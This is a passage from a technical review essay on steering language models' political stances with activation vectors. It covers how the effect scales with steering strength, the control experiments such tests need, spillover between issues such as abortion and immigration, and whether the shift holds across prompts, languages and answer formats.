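| α | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
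|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability of a right-leaning answer | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

Each step adds the same amount to the log-odds, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid), and the gains shrink once it passes 50%. The first two steps to the right add 23 percentage points each, the third adds 15, and a fourth would add 7.

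Steering six units to the right raises the probability by 61 percentage points, while steering six units to the left lowers it by only 25. The vector is equally strong in both directions, but the model starts on the left and has less room to move that way.

The log-odds rise in a straight line if the model's choice depends on its activation h in the same way as a logistic probe's output does, with log-odds of w·h + b. Replacing h with h + αv gives

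w·h + b + α(w·v)

so each unit of α adds w·v, whatever the prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a model of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They built steering vectors with contrastive activation addition for five personas, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one, and asked the model whether it would say various statements. They also placed up to 128 example answers in the prompt and assumed that these examples and the steering vector each add their own term to the log-odds. On data that they had not used for fitting, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over the five personas.

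As steering strength increased, the probability followed a sigmoid, rising almost linearly between strengths of −1 and 1 and then levelling off. The formula held for strengths up to 3 for three of the personas and up to 1.5 for the other two. Much stronger steering broke the pattern, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to average behaviour, so its high accuracy does not mean it can predict single answers.

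Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived a sigmoid for a simplified language model. They also showed that most single words follow a different curve, which rises and then falls. A made-up example shows why. Suppose the next word can be neutral, mildly conservative or strongly conservative, and each unit of α multiplies the weight of the mild word by 2.7 and that of the strong word by 7.4. After rescaling so that the three probabilities add up to 100%, we get:

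| α | Neutral word | Mildly conservative word | Strongly conservative word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

The combined share of the two conservative words rises from 10% to almost 100% along an S-shaped curve. The mild word's share rises at first, then falls as the strong word replaces it. If political vectors behave like this, stronger steering will replace moderate conservative wording with slogans, even after the overall direction of the answers has stopped changing.

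Taimeskhanov and colleagues mostly found the predicted S-shape when they tested eleven models with traits such as joy and evil. The exceptions occurred in settings where a punctuation mark became the most likely next token and the output degenerated. They also proved that at extreme steering strengths the next-token probabilities no longer depend on the prompt, because the steering vector outweighs everything else in the activation.

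*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), which covers 50 behaviours, instead reports an inverted U, in which the expression of a trait rises and then falls as steering gets stronger. The two shapes are compatible if the inverted U includes strengths at which the text breaks down. A judge can't find a trait in a string of punctuation marks, so the score falls at those strengths.

The steady rise that Kim and colleagues describe could be the nearly straight middle part of a sigmoid. They report correlations, which cannot distinguish a sigmoid from a straight line, and give no separate slopes for left and right steering. The log-odds model predicts that steering left changes the stance less than steering right, because GPT-4o rated all three models' unsteered essays as liberal on average. Llama's essays on same-sex marriage fit this prediction, since they hardly changed at −20 and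 changed clearly at +20, but they are only one example.

### What a convincing test needs

A large enough push in any direction disturbs a model, so a steering test needs a control that adds random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. Srivastav (2026) used this control for output language in *Steering the Language Axis*. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B and a strength of 5, a vector pointing from English to Chinese made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors. Reversing the vector cut the Chinese share of answers to Chinese prompts from 89.0% to 0.1%, while random vectors lowered it only to 86.6%. In the late layers of Llama-3.2-1B, however, random vectors did cause some drift between languages.

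This control is especially important in politics because garbled essays, like scrambled questionnaire answers, can look moderate. If the rater gives them a 4, "neither conservative nor liberal", a left-leaning model's average score moves right even though the vector had no political effect.

Kim and colleagues do not report a test of steering with random vectors, but their results give some indirect evidence that the shift is not just damage to the model. Damage that depends only on the length of the push would be equal at −20 and +20, so it would produce a correlation near zero. The positive correlations show that the sign of α matters, but not how much of the shift at a given strength comes from politics and how much from disruption. A stricter control would be to steer, at matched length, with the probes they had already trained on shuffled ideology scores. This would show what a vector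 built the same way does without any political information.

The second requirement is several answers at each setting, because a language model picks its words partly at random. Kim and colleagues generated one essay per setting. Their six head counts give six essays for each model, issue and strength, but these are not true repeats because the amount of steering differs. Taimeskhanov and colleagues generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength. Even 32 completions are too few to distinguish a true right-leaning share of 50% from 60% on a single prompt, because the standard error at 50% is about 9 percentage points.

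Bigelow and colleagues avoided this noise by reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, which can reveal effects that sampled text hides. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that a concept's probability can rise substantially while the concept remains too rare to appear often in the samples. The stance may then seem not to move at low strengths and to change suddenly at higher ones. However, reading probabilities directly only works with fixed answer options.

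Raters should also not know which setting produced a text. Kim and colleagues ensured this by including only the essay and the scale in their rating prompt. Potter and colleagues chose their settings by reading the steered answers themselves, which is a reasonable way to tune a vector but does not replace blind rating.

Refusals need to be counted separately, since an answer that takes no position would also tend to score 4. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o a scale with no option for refusals or unreadable text, and they report no separate refusal rate. The opening words they prefilled probably kept refusals rare.

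### Evidence from newer models

Political steering studies from 2026 use newer models but do not repeat this experiment. Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 2024 model, on 150 unfinished sentences at strengths between 15% and 30% of the activation's length. The published examples show each sentence steered in both directions at a single strength, so they illustrate the effect but not how it changes with strength.

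Even the weakest push could reverse the stance. At 15%, the sentence "Medicare for All would" continued with talk of more equitable healthcare when Tam steered left and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when Tam steered right. At 20%, "Repealing Obamacare would" led to arguments against repeal in both directions. For "Packing the Supreme Court would be", the left push produced a warning against adding judges, and the right push produced text that first called the move a power grab by Trump and then defended it as constitutional. The same strength can reverse one answer and leave another unchanged or move it the wrong way. This fits the finding by Taimeskhanov and colleagues that the best strength depends on the prompt.

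Tam (2026) confirmed in a follow-up, *The Neutral Mask*, that steering had sometimes moved the text in the opposite direction to the one intended. The follow-up compares Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its base model, the version before Meta trained it to follow instructions and align with human preferences. On 84 unfinished sentences, the base model often took a side, while the Instruct version gave balanced answers throughout. The activations' positions along the partisan direction also covered a narrower range in the Instruct version (0.40) than in the base model (1.75). However, Tam had trained the probe on the Instruct version, so its scores may not mean the same thing in the base model.

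Tam then steered both models with the probe direction and five sparse autoencoder features, at strengths of −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6. With 12 prompts, this gave 360 outputs per model, again one per prompt at each setting. Tam concludes that alignment training stops the partisan features from affecting the output but leaves the underlying direction in place, so other methods can still reactivate it.

If an aligned model normally gives a balanced answer, the simple log-odds model needs a third outcome. Steering to the right must then overcome the balanced answer as well as the left-leaning one, and weak steering may have no visible effect. Kim and colleagues largely prevented balanced answers by starting each answer with "I believe that", so their results may overstate how far the same steering strength would move a chat model's answer to an ordinary question. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that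 their own model is limited to two outcomes.

*Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) describes a method that varies the steering strength from one answer to the next. It builds vectors from Political Compass Test statements and, to avoid overcorrection, adjusts the strength up to a set maximum according to how uncertain the model is. This addresses the problem that a fixed α can be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. A dose-response test of such a method would have to record the strength applied to each answer, not just the maximum.

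## Does steering on one issue move the model on others?

Kim and colleagues built their vectors from lawmakers' voting scores, and Tam used party labels, so we should expect both kinds of vector to shift a model's answers on many issues at once. A vector for a single issue ought to be narrower. If steering a model against abortion also changes its answers on immigration, people who ask about immigration get a slant that nobody chose.

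### Anthropic's experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports an early measurement of this effect in Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's mid-sized model of early 2024. The researchers picked 29 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features out of millions, mostly ones related to social bias or politics, and steered with one at a time at nine strengths between −20 and 20.

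The model's accuracy held up fairly well at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range, both on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions from many subjects, and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. The limits were about the same for all 29 features, although these represented things as different as Asian food and refusal. This suggests that the damage depends more on the strength of the steering than on its direction.

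The political tests stayed within −5 and 5. They used multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration, written by a language model. The table gives the change in the share of conservative answers as the strength increased, in percentage points:

| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing ideologies | −47 | −25 (from 25% to near 0%) |
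| Political neutrality | +18 (from 32% to 50%) | +24 |

Steering with the pro-life feature shifted immigration answers 43% as much as abortion answers, even though the feature does not seem to activate on texts about immigration. Steering with a feature specifically about immigration raised anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points.

This contrast is less surprising given that the immigration feature responds to the idea of foreigners taking jobs from native workers, which is only one part of the debate. The feature's label describes the texts that activate it, which could include texts that reject the idea. Adding the feature may therefore bring up the subject without moving the model toward either side. The 21.6 points for the pro-life feature are better evidence of spillover than the gap between the two features.

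Spillover also occurred outside politics. Steering a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13% on BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes.

Anthropic cautions that small changes, such as the 3.9-point one, are unreliable because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question. They also steered the model while it read the user's question, not just while it answered, so the pro-life feature could have changed how the model interpreted a question about immigration.

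### The neutrality feature

Anthropic interprets the rise in anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50% as a move toward neutrality. The same feature also moved immigration answers 24 points to the right. Both changes make sense if the model starts on the left and the feature moves it toward the centre.

However, a model that gives the same answer regardless of the question can also look neutral. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) tested a steered Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, on five sets of two-option questions, one of them about opposition to immigration. As steering got stronger, the model gave the same answer to every question, so its scores converged on 0.5.

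Claude 3 Sonnet's MMLU accuracy makes a complete breakdown unlikely at steering strengths up to 5, but its answers could still have stopped depending on the political content of the questions. Swapping the answer options would help to check this, because a model that always picks option A would then appear to reverse its view on every question.

Two other features, one for neutrality and impartiality and one for multiple perspectives, tended to lower bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. Raising the multiple-perspectives feature from 0 to 5 cut the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7% without reducing accuracy on the benchmark. The neutrality and impartiality feature reduced accuracy slightly.

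### Prompts spill over too

Durmus et al. (2024), in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, also gave Claude 3 Sonnet written instructions to hold certain views, without any steering. Instructions about abortion changed its answers on both issues:

| View in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.1% | 40.9% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
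| Mixed feelings | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.5% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.1% | 48.5% |

Changing the abortion prompts from general support to general opposition raised anti-abortion answers by 70 points and anti-immigration answers by 35, or 50% as much. The equivalent change in the immigration prompts raised anti-immigration answers by 48 points and anti-abortion answers by 22, a ratio of 47%. The pro-life feature's ratio of 43% is close to both, so its relative spillover was roughly what an ordinary instruction would cause.

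The strongly worded prompts don't fit a single left-right scale. On such a scale, a strong supporter of abortion rights should be at least as favourable to immigration as a moderate one, but the strong prompt produced far more anti-immigration answers. Conservative prompts on either issue also produced between 48% and 52% conservative answers on the other. The model may have lost its usual left lean on the other issue without adopting a conservative view, as it may have with the neutrality feature.

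### Separate vectors for different kinds of politics

One way to make steering more precise is to replace the single left-right line with several narrower ones. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, a paper published at the AAAI conference in 2026, use four dimensions:

- economic, from equality (left) to the market (right)
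- diplomatic, from a global outlook to a national one
- civil, from liberty to authority
- social, from progress to tradition

France's National Front is their example of why one left-right line isn't enough. The party is usually described as far right but supports some left-leaning economic policies.

Hu and colleagues collected 970 news headlines on 17 topics and had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about the event in each headline. Each topic belongs to a broader dimension, such as diplomatic for immigration and civil for abortion. The researchers built vectors for each dimension in eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using differences of means, principal components and probes.

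Hu and colleagues count concept vectors as disentangled if vectors from the same dimension are strongly correlated and vectors from different dimensions are not. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the vector for economic equality, a left-wing concept, had a similarity of 0.85 with the vector for civil authority, a right-wing one. At layer 28 the similarity was −0.17. They conclude that the model mixes these concepts in its early layers and separates them later.

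The high similarity between the vectors in the early layers may partly result from the method. The vectors are principal components, and it is hard to tell which end of a component is left in the early layers because the activations for left-wing and right-wing texts barely differ there. The method also doesn't force the dimensions apart. The researchers sort the training texts by dimension and assume that the activations will separate accordingly, but they don't subtract what the vectors have in common.

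One of their tests suggests that some overlap remains between the dimensions. They applied each dimension's probe to questionnaire statements from all four dimensions and report that the probes stayed accurate. If this holds for each probe separately, the economic probe also separates left-wing from right-wing statements on religion or free speech, which a purely economic probe could not do.

In the steering examples, the model's answers on economic questions clearly shifted. Hu and colleagues steered layers 15 to 25 of Mistral-7B and asked it about inheritance as a legitimate form of wealth. Without steering, the model described both sides. When steered left, it objected that inheritance doesn't reflect personal effort. When steered right at a strength of 1.5, it supported inheritance but added that everyone should have access to financial resources. At a strength of 2, it called inheritance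 "a fantastic way to pass on assets", and at 2.5 it repeated fragments such as "agree agree".

When asked whether taxing the rich to help the poor has a positive or negative social impact, the unsteered model tended toward "positive". Steering it to the right made "negative" the more likely next word in the later layers, but the last two layers replaced it with "subject", as in "this is a subjective question". In Llama 3 8B, the word "neutral" became more likely when the vector opposed the input's political leaning. Some topics, such as healthcare, were hard to steer. Hu and colleagues suspect that the vectors included US-specific ideas because their news sources were mostly American.

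All the published examples of steered answers are about economics, so they don't show whether the economic vector also changes answers on abortion, immigration or religion. The similarity scores can't show this either, because two vectors that point in different directions can still affect the same answers after later layers process them.

Separate vectors would be most useful if someone could set several at once, for example left on economics and right on immigration. Hu and colleagues leave this to future work. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues tried eight ways of combining vectors for opposition to immigration, agreeableness, short-term thinking, sycophancy and wealth seeking into one. Only short-term thinking moved substantially in the intended direction. The combined vector generally reduced the model's opposition to immigration instead of increasing it. Adding each vector at its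 own layer, from 11 to 15, worked better, but the effect on immigration was still smaller than when the immigration vector was used alone, and it appeared only at low strengths.

### Two explanations for spillover

The model may have learned that certain opinions go together. If opponents of abortion in its training text also tend to favour less immigration, a good text predictor has to represent that link. Even a vector purely about abortion could then change answers on immigration, because later layers would predict one view from the other.

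Alternatively, the vector may encode something broader than the issue, such as party identity, an angry tone or a general readiness to take sides. This broader part would affect the model's answers to every political question, whether or not the model links the issues.

The prompt experiment produced similar spillover without a vector, so a badly built vector isn't needed for spillover. This favours learned links, but it doesn't show how the model connects the two issues. An instruction to oppose abortion may also lead the model to play a typical conservative, in which case the spillover would come from party identity.

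Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for a connection between stances on different topics inside four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They changed the models' stance by fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights, instead of steering. For each of six topics, they trained a left-wing and a right-wing version and identified the neurons whose activity differed most between the two. Neurons that met the threshold on all six topics counted as general, and those that met it on fewer counted as topic-specific. About 4.35% of all neurons were general and 0.65% were topic-specific.

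The researchers tested the general and topic-specific neurons by copying their activity from a right-wing version of the model into the original while it wrote. Copying the general neurons' activity moved the original model's stance to the right on all topics, while copying the topic-specific neurons' activity mainly moved its stance on their own topic.

They then froze the general neurons while training Llama 3.1 8B to lean right on one topic at a time. Averaged over the six topics, their error measure for unwanted movement on the other topics fell from 0.63 to 0.42. The paper reports a reduction of about 20%, which seems to be the absolute drop of 0.21; the relative reduction is about a third. Freezing randomly chosen neurons did not help.

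This is good evidence that a shared component causes part of the spillover, but that component may not be political. Neurons with generally large activity can show large differences on every topic, and the left-wing and right-wing training answers may also differ in tone. In one published example about race and criminal justice, the left-wing answer makes a direct claim, while the right-wing answer is hedged and warns against generalising. Freezing the general neurons left two thirds of the unwanted movement in place, so they do not account for all of it.

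The evidence that steering vectors are too broad is stronger in work on ethics. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They tested both on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B. A prompt for either framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, but both vectors moved the two scores in the same direction. At the lower of two steering strengths, between a fifth and more than half of the paired answers were word-for-word identical.

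Each vector came from comparing an instruction to apply a framework with a neutral instruction. It mostly captured the request to apply some framework, and the part that distinguished the two frameworks made up only 5 to 8% of its squared length. Vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones, built the same way, did separate. The problem therefore depends on how much the two targets have in common.

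A political vector has the same weakness if only one side of its contrast takes a position, as in Potter and colleagues' contrast between Democrats and independents. Contrasting opponents of immigration with supporters avoids this, but the vector can still reflect party identity and differences in tone.

Tam's data show that a score on a party direction can reflect something other than party. The 84 unfinished sentences that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct continued with balanced text, including one about cooking steak, averaged 0.169 on the party direction, further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet (0.080). The five SAE features that Tam had linked to policy content were inactive on these sentences, so the score must have come from something else. Steering along this direction changed the wording as well as the stance. The model called Bernie Sanders "a champion of the working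 class" when steered one way and "the radical left" when steered the other.

The best explanation probably depends on how the vector was made. A vector trained on party labels contains party identity by design. The pro-life feature came from an SAE trained without political labels, and it spilled over about as much as a prompt did. That makes a learned link more plausible in that case, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one feature in one model.

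### How to tell the explanations apart

Xu and Sun compare each vector with one built in the same way for a competing target, and they suggest that the same test could work for political perspectives. To adapt it to two issues, let A(v) be the change in anti-abortion answers under a vector v, and I(v) the change in anti-immigration answers. With one vector for abortion, a, and one for immigration, m, the average advantage of using the right vector for each issue is

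½ {[A(a) − A(m)] + [I(m) − I(a)]}

To test whether two steering vectors are issue-specific, take each issue and subtract the effect of the other issue's vector from the effect of its own. If the average difference is near zero, the vectors are interchangeable on average. In the study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the immigration feature shifted the model by 3.9 points on immigration and the abortion feature shifted it by 21.6, a difference of −17.7 points, so the abortion feature was better at steering the model on immigration. The differences for the two issues should also be reported separately, because a strong vector paired with a weak one can make one difference positive and the other negative, and these offset each other in the average.

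This comparison would measure spillover but not explain it. To find the cause, a researcher could build an abortion vector from pairs of texts matched for party and tone. In one set, each pair would come from a Democrat who opposes abortion and a Democrat who supports it, writing equally calmly. A second set would do the same with Republicans. If the resulting vector still moved the model's answers on immigration, learned links between opinions would be the better explanation. If it moved only answers on abortion, the spillover from ordinary abortion vectors would probably come from party identity or tone.

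A second check would be to compare spillover across issues. If the spillover comes from learned links between opinions, it should be strong only between opinions that often occur together, and it should vary by country. In a French context, for instance, steering toward the National Front's view of immigration could move economic answers to the left. If the spillover comes from an angry tone, it should affect all issues in much the same way, including non-political ones.

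The model's stance may simply be easier to move on some issues than on others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) finds that the size of a side effect depends largely on which behaviour changes, not on which behaviour the vector was built for. Immigration may be one of the easier issues, since it was among those on which Kim and colleagues steered most reliably. The test therefore also needs a control with random vectors.

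The researcher should also ask each question in a new conversation, so that an answer on abortion can't influence the one on immigration.

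## Does the shift survive a change of wording, format or language?

A steering vector that shifts a model's answers on immigration in a researcher's test may fail when a user words the question differently, asks for an essay instead of a choice between two options, or writes in Turkish.

### The same question under a different prompt

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built contrastive activation addition (CAA) vectors for 40 behaviours in Llama-2-7b-chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-chat. Three of the behaviours are political: believing that abortion should be illegal, opposing LGBTQ rights and being politically liberal. The others range from an interest in music to a desire for power. Every test item has two answers, A and B, which stand for "Yes" and "No" for the political behaviours.

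The researchers added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times its size, and measured the log-odds of the target answer against the other answer at each. They fitted a straight line to the results and called its slope the steerability. A slope of 2 means that adding the vector once raises the log-odds by 2, enough to raise the target answer's probability from 50% to 88%.

They then tested the vectors under different prompts. In some tests, they put a sentence such as "You are politically liberal", or its negation, before the user's question. In a harder version, they built the vector under a system prompt that stated the trait and tested it on user messages that stated the opposite, or the other way round.

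Behaviours that steered well under the original prompts usually steered well under the new ones, with a rank correlation across behaviours of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Rank correlation compares only order, so it would still be 1 if every slope halved. On average, the vectors worked less well under the new prompts, especially in Qwen.

Vectors also tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, but the relationship was weak (the correlation between the gap in behaviour and the success of the transfer was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). This is a drawback, since people steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't already show. It could matter a lot in politics, because Törnberg and Schimmel found that a model's answers change sharply when the user mentions being a conservative Republican. A vector built from neutral prompts might work least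 well for those users.

### Items that move the wrong way

Even with the prompt unchanged, steerability varied widely between items in the same dataset, and for several behaviours almost half of the items moved in the wrong direction. An average can hide this and make the vector look successful. For example, if 55 of 100 items gain 3 points of log-odds and 45 lose 1, the average gain is 1.2.

Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to the answer labels. In some datasets, steering worked much better when the target answer was B than when it was A, and in others the reverse was true. This happened even though they had balanced the letters in the training data. Balancing is still a sensible precaution, but it evidently doesn't guarantee that the vector works equally well for both letters.

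Even a small preference for one answer letter can make a vector move many items the wrong way. Suppose a vector adds s to the log-odds of the target meaning and c to the log-odds of answering B, regardless of what B means. The slope is then s + c when the target answer is B and s − c when it is A. With s = 1 and c = 1.5, the slopes are 2.5 and −0.5. If the target answer is B in half of the items, the other half move the wrong way while the average slope is still 1. Real datasets are less tidy, and for many of the 40 behaviours the labels explained only a small part of the variation.

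The same reasoning applies to "Yes" and "No" answers. Steering generally worked better toward "Yes", so an anti-abortion vector with this bias would look strong on the statement "Abortion should be illegal" and weak on "Abortion should be legal". A political test set therefore needs statements in both directions, with results reported separately for each.

### Predicting which vectors will be reliable

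Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs in the training activations that steering would be unreliable. The study applied CAA to Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 datasets about a model's behaviour and personality from the same collection Tan and colleagues used.

One predictor of reliable steering is directional agreement, the cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector, which is the average of those differences. Two pairs with the differences (2, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0) have the average (2, 1, 0), and their similarities to it are 0.89 and 0.95. If the differences are instead (2, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 0), the average is (0.5, 1, 0) and the similarities fall to 0.45 and 0.60. This second vector represents neither pair well, so we should expect it to work on some inputs and fail on others.

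The other predictor is how cleanly the two groups of activations separate along the vector. Braun compared many behaviours using one method, whereas Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared several methods on the same data and found that the direction with the best separation steered poorly. Good separation may therefore indicate that a behaviour is easy to steer, but not which method will steer it best.

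Braun also compared seven types of training prompt. For the same behaviour, these produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that steered reliably with one type tended to do so with the others. If a behaviour steers badly, rewording the training prompts is therefore unlikely to help. Braun's explanation is that a single straight direction is too simple to represent many behaviours.

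"Left-wing" may be one of these concepts, since it covers taxes, abortion and policing, and the differences between paired texts on such separate issues could easily point in different directions. Checking whether the directions agree takes little compute because it requires no generated text, so it makes sense to do this before steering with any left-right vector.

### An English vector in five languages

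Gurgurov and colleagues tested whether the shift survives a change of language in Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model. They trained a probe on the output of each attention head to tell 1,280 liberal English texts from 1,280 conservative ones, and kept the K heads with the most accurate probes. The steering direction v for each head is the difference between the average activations for the two classes, scaled to length 1.

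While the model answered, they added ασv to the head's output, where σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along v. The strength α is therefore the size of the shift in standard deviations. The main experiment used α = 25 and K = 256, which shifted the outputs of a quarter of the model's heads by 25 standard deviations, far more than ordinary text would.

The best probe, in layer 30 of 32, was right 90% of the time. Many of the other accurate probes were in layers 26 to 31. Kim and colleagues had found that steering late layers did almost nothing in Llama 2, so some of these 256 additions may have had little effect.

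Gurgurov and colleagues measured political stance with the Political Compass Test (PCT). They presented each of its 62 propositions with 11 different lead-ins, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "Give your verdict on the following proposition". They took the propositions in each language from the PCT's website and machine-translated the lead-ins.

In English, steering moved the average position in the intended direction with all 11 lead-ins. The same English vectors also moved the model's answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The paper plots the positions but gives no coordinates, so its results support conclusions about the direction of the shift but not precise comparisons of its size by axis, language or strength.

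The 11 lead-ins also test wording, but only mildly, because the proposition never changes. A harder test would reverse the proposition, for example by replacing "Rent control should be extended" with "Rent control should be abolished". A vector that only makes the model more agreeable would push its answers to the two statements in opposite political directions.

Steering often made answers unusable outside English. The table shows the average number of refusals and irrelevant answers out of 62, with 256 heads steered:

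| Language | Unsteered | Right, α = 20 | Right, α = 25 | Right, α = 30 | Left, α = 20 | Left, α = 25 | Left, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 19.8 | 32.8 | 30.2 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 19.5 | 25.6 | 37.1 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 34.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| French | 8.2 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 10.3 |

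Similar figures for unsteered models are described as percentages in the paper's text but labeled as counts in its captions, and the smallest values only make sense as counts. For example, one unusable answer across 11 runs averages 0.09, the figure reported for Turkish steered right at α = 25.

The model's answers in Turkish broke down only when it was steered left, while its answers in Romanian broke down first when it was steered right. In French, steering right produced more unusable answers at α = 20 than at α = 30. In Turkish, steering left at α = 25 made more than half of the answers unusable, so the plotted position depends on about 29 of the 62 propositions. If the scoring skips unusable answers, the position drifts toward a fixed point set by the scoring key, which can look like a change of stance.

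Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the differences may reflect how much training data the model had in each language. The results for French and Slovenian don't fit this explanation well. Llama 3.1 officially supports French but not Slovenian, yet Slovenian had fewer unusable answers than French at five of the six settings.

The unsteered model's political position also varies by language. Gurgurov and colleagues compared its scores in 14 languages, which make 91 pairs. On the social axis, scores differed significantly in 19 pairs, including English–French, English–Romanian and English–Slovenian. On the economic axis, only two pairs differed significantly. So even if a vector shifted the model by the same amount in every language, its social positions would still differ between languages.

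### Choosing a letter and writing an essay

A vector learned from A/B questions may change the letter a model picks without changing its essays. The prompt of an A/B question contains both positions, and the model chooses between them with one token. An activation recorded at that token may therefore encode something like "the next letter belongs to the anti-immigration option". An essay has no options to match, and the model has to produce the arguments itself over hundreds of tokens, so adding the vector might have little effect.

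Conversely, a vector learned from speeches or tweets can change essays without changing multiple-choice answers. It may encode vocabulary and tone, which can affect every sentence of an essay but can't appear in a single-letter answer. An essay can also become more partisan while its position stays the same, as in Kim and colleagues' example of the nuclear energy law. Asking only whether the model supports or opposes a policy would not reveal this change.

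The way a test records answers adds to the mismatch. Gurgurov and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token as its answer, so the answer changed only when another option became more likely. Suppose a question has two options. If steering lowers the probability of the left-wing option from 90% to 60%, the log-odds fall by 1.8 but the recorded answer stays the same. If steering lowers it from 55% to 45%, the answer flips even though the log-odds fall by only 0.4. A few items on which the model was nearly undecided can therefore make a questionnaire score jump, while much larger shifts on other items leave it unchanged.

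Tan and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended text is the setting that ultimately matters, but they used multiple choice because open text is hard to score objectively and earlier work had found that the two formats generally agree. Part of the evidence for this agreement is that once an answer begins with A or B, the rest usually argues for the chosen option. This is reassuring for answers that begin with a letter, but chatbots rarely begin that way when someone asks about a topic like immigration policy.

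### One direction on three tasks

In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a University of Chicago master's thesis, Zhang (2026) applied the same political directions to several types of text tasks. The directions came from probes trained on US lawmakers' voting scores, as in the study by Kim and colleagues. Zhang steered Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at strengths between −30 (liberal) and +30 (conservative).

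In the first task, Llama 2 had to label statements as leaning liberal or conservative. GPT-4o-mini wrote the 240 statements in the names of 40 lawmakers on six issues, including abortion, the border wall and military aid to Ukraine. When Zhang steered Llama 2 to the left, it labelled most of the statements conservative. Steering it to the right made it label many of the same statements liberal. It is as if the model labelled each statement relative to its own political position, so that a model steered to the left would label a centrist statement conservative.

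The other models were less consistent than Llama 2. Zhang measured the correlation between α and the average label for five numbers of steered heads. For Llama 2 it was between −0.72 and −0.99 each time. For Qwen it was negative four times out of five, and for Llama 3.1 it was positive four times out of five, which means that steering left usually made Llama 3.1 call more statements liberal. Each correlation rests on only seven steering strengths, so values smaller than about 0.75 in size could easily be due to chance. The thesis scores a liberal label as +2 and a conservative one as −2, and on that scale the pattern in Llama 2, which is clear in the thesis's chart, should produce a positive correlation. Since the reported correlations for Llama 2 are negative, the calculation probably used the opposite scale.

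Zhang suggests that later training merged Llama 3.1's own ideology with its perception of bias. A simpler possibility is that steering a model to the left has two opposing effects. It may shift the model's point of view, which makes statements look more conservative, but it may also make the model more likely to answer "liberal". The stronger effect could differ between models.

In the second task, a forced choice, Zhang told the model to answer as a liberal or a conservative and asked whether it would pick Joe Biden or Donald Trump for president. Zhang limited the steering strength to ±20 here because stronger steering often produced incoherent answers. With the liberal persona, all three models chose Biden regardless of the steering. With the conservative persona, steering right moved Llama 3.1 and Qwen slightly toward Trump but made Llama 2 more likely to choose Biden.

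Zhang offers several explanations, including that safety training favours Biden and that the choice depends on what the model has learned about the candidates. The persona may also have fixed the answer too firmly for the vector to change it. Every prompt contained a persona, so the experiment can't separate the persona's effect from a general resistance to steering on votes.

The vector clearly changed the text in the third task, which was to rewrite a statement in neutral language. At α = −30, the model added a passage about "systemic oppression" to a statement about transgender bathroom access. At α = +30, it emphasized individuals' privacy and actions before becoming incoherent.

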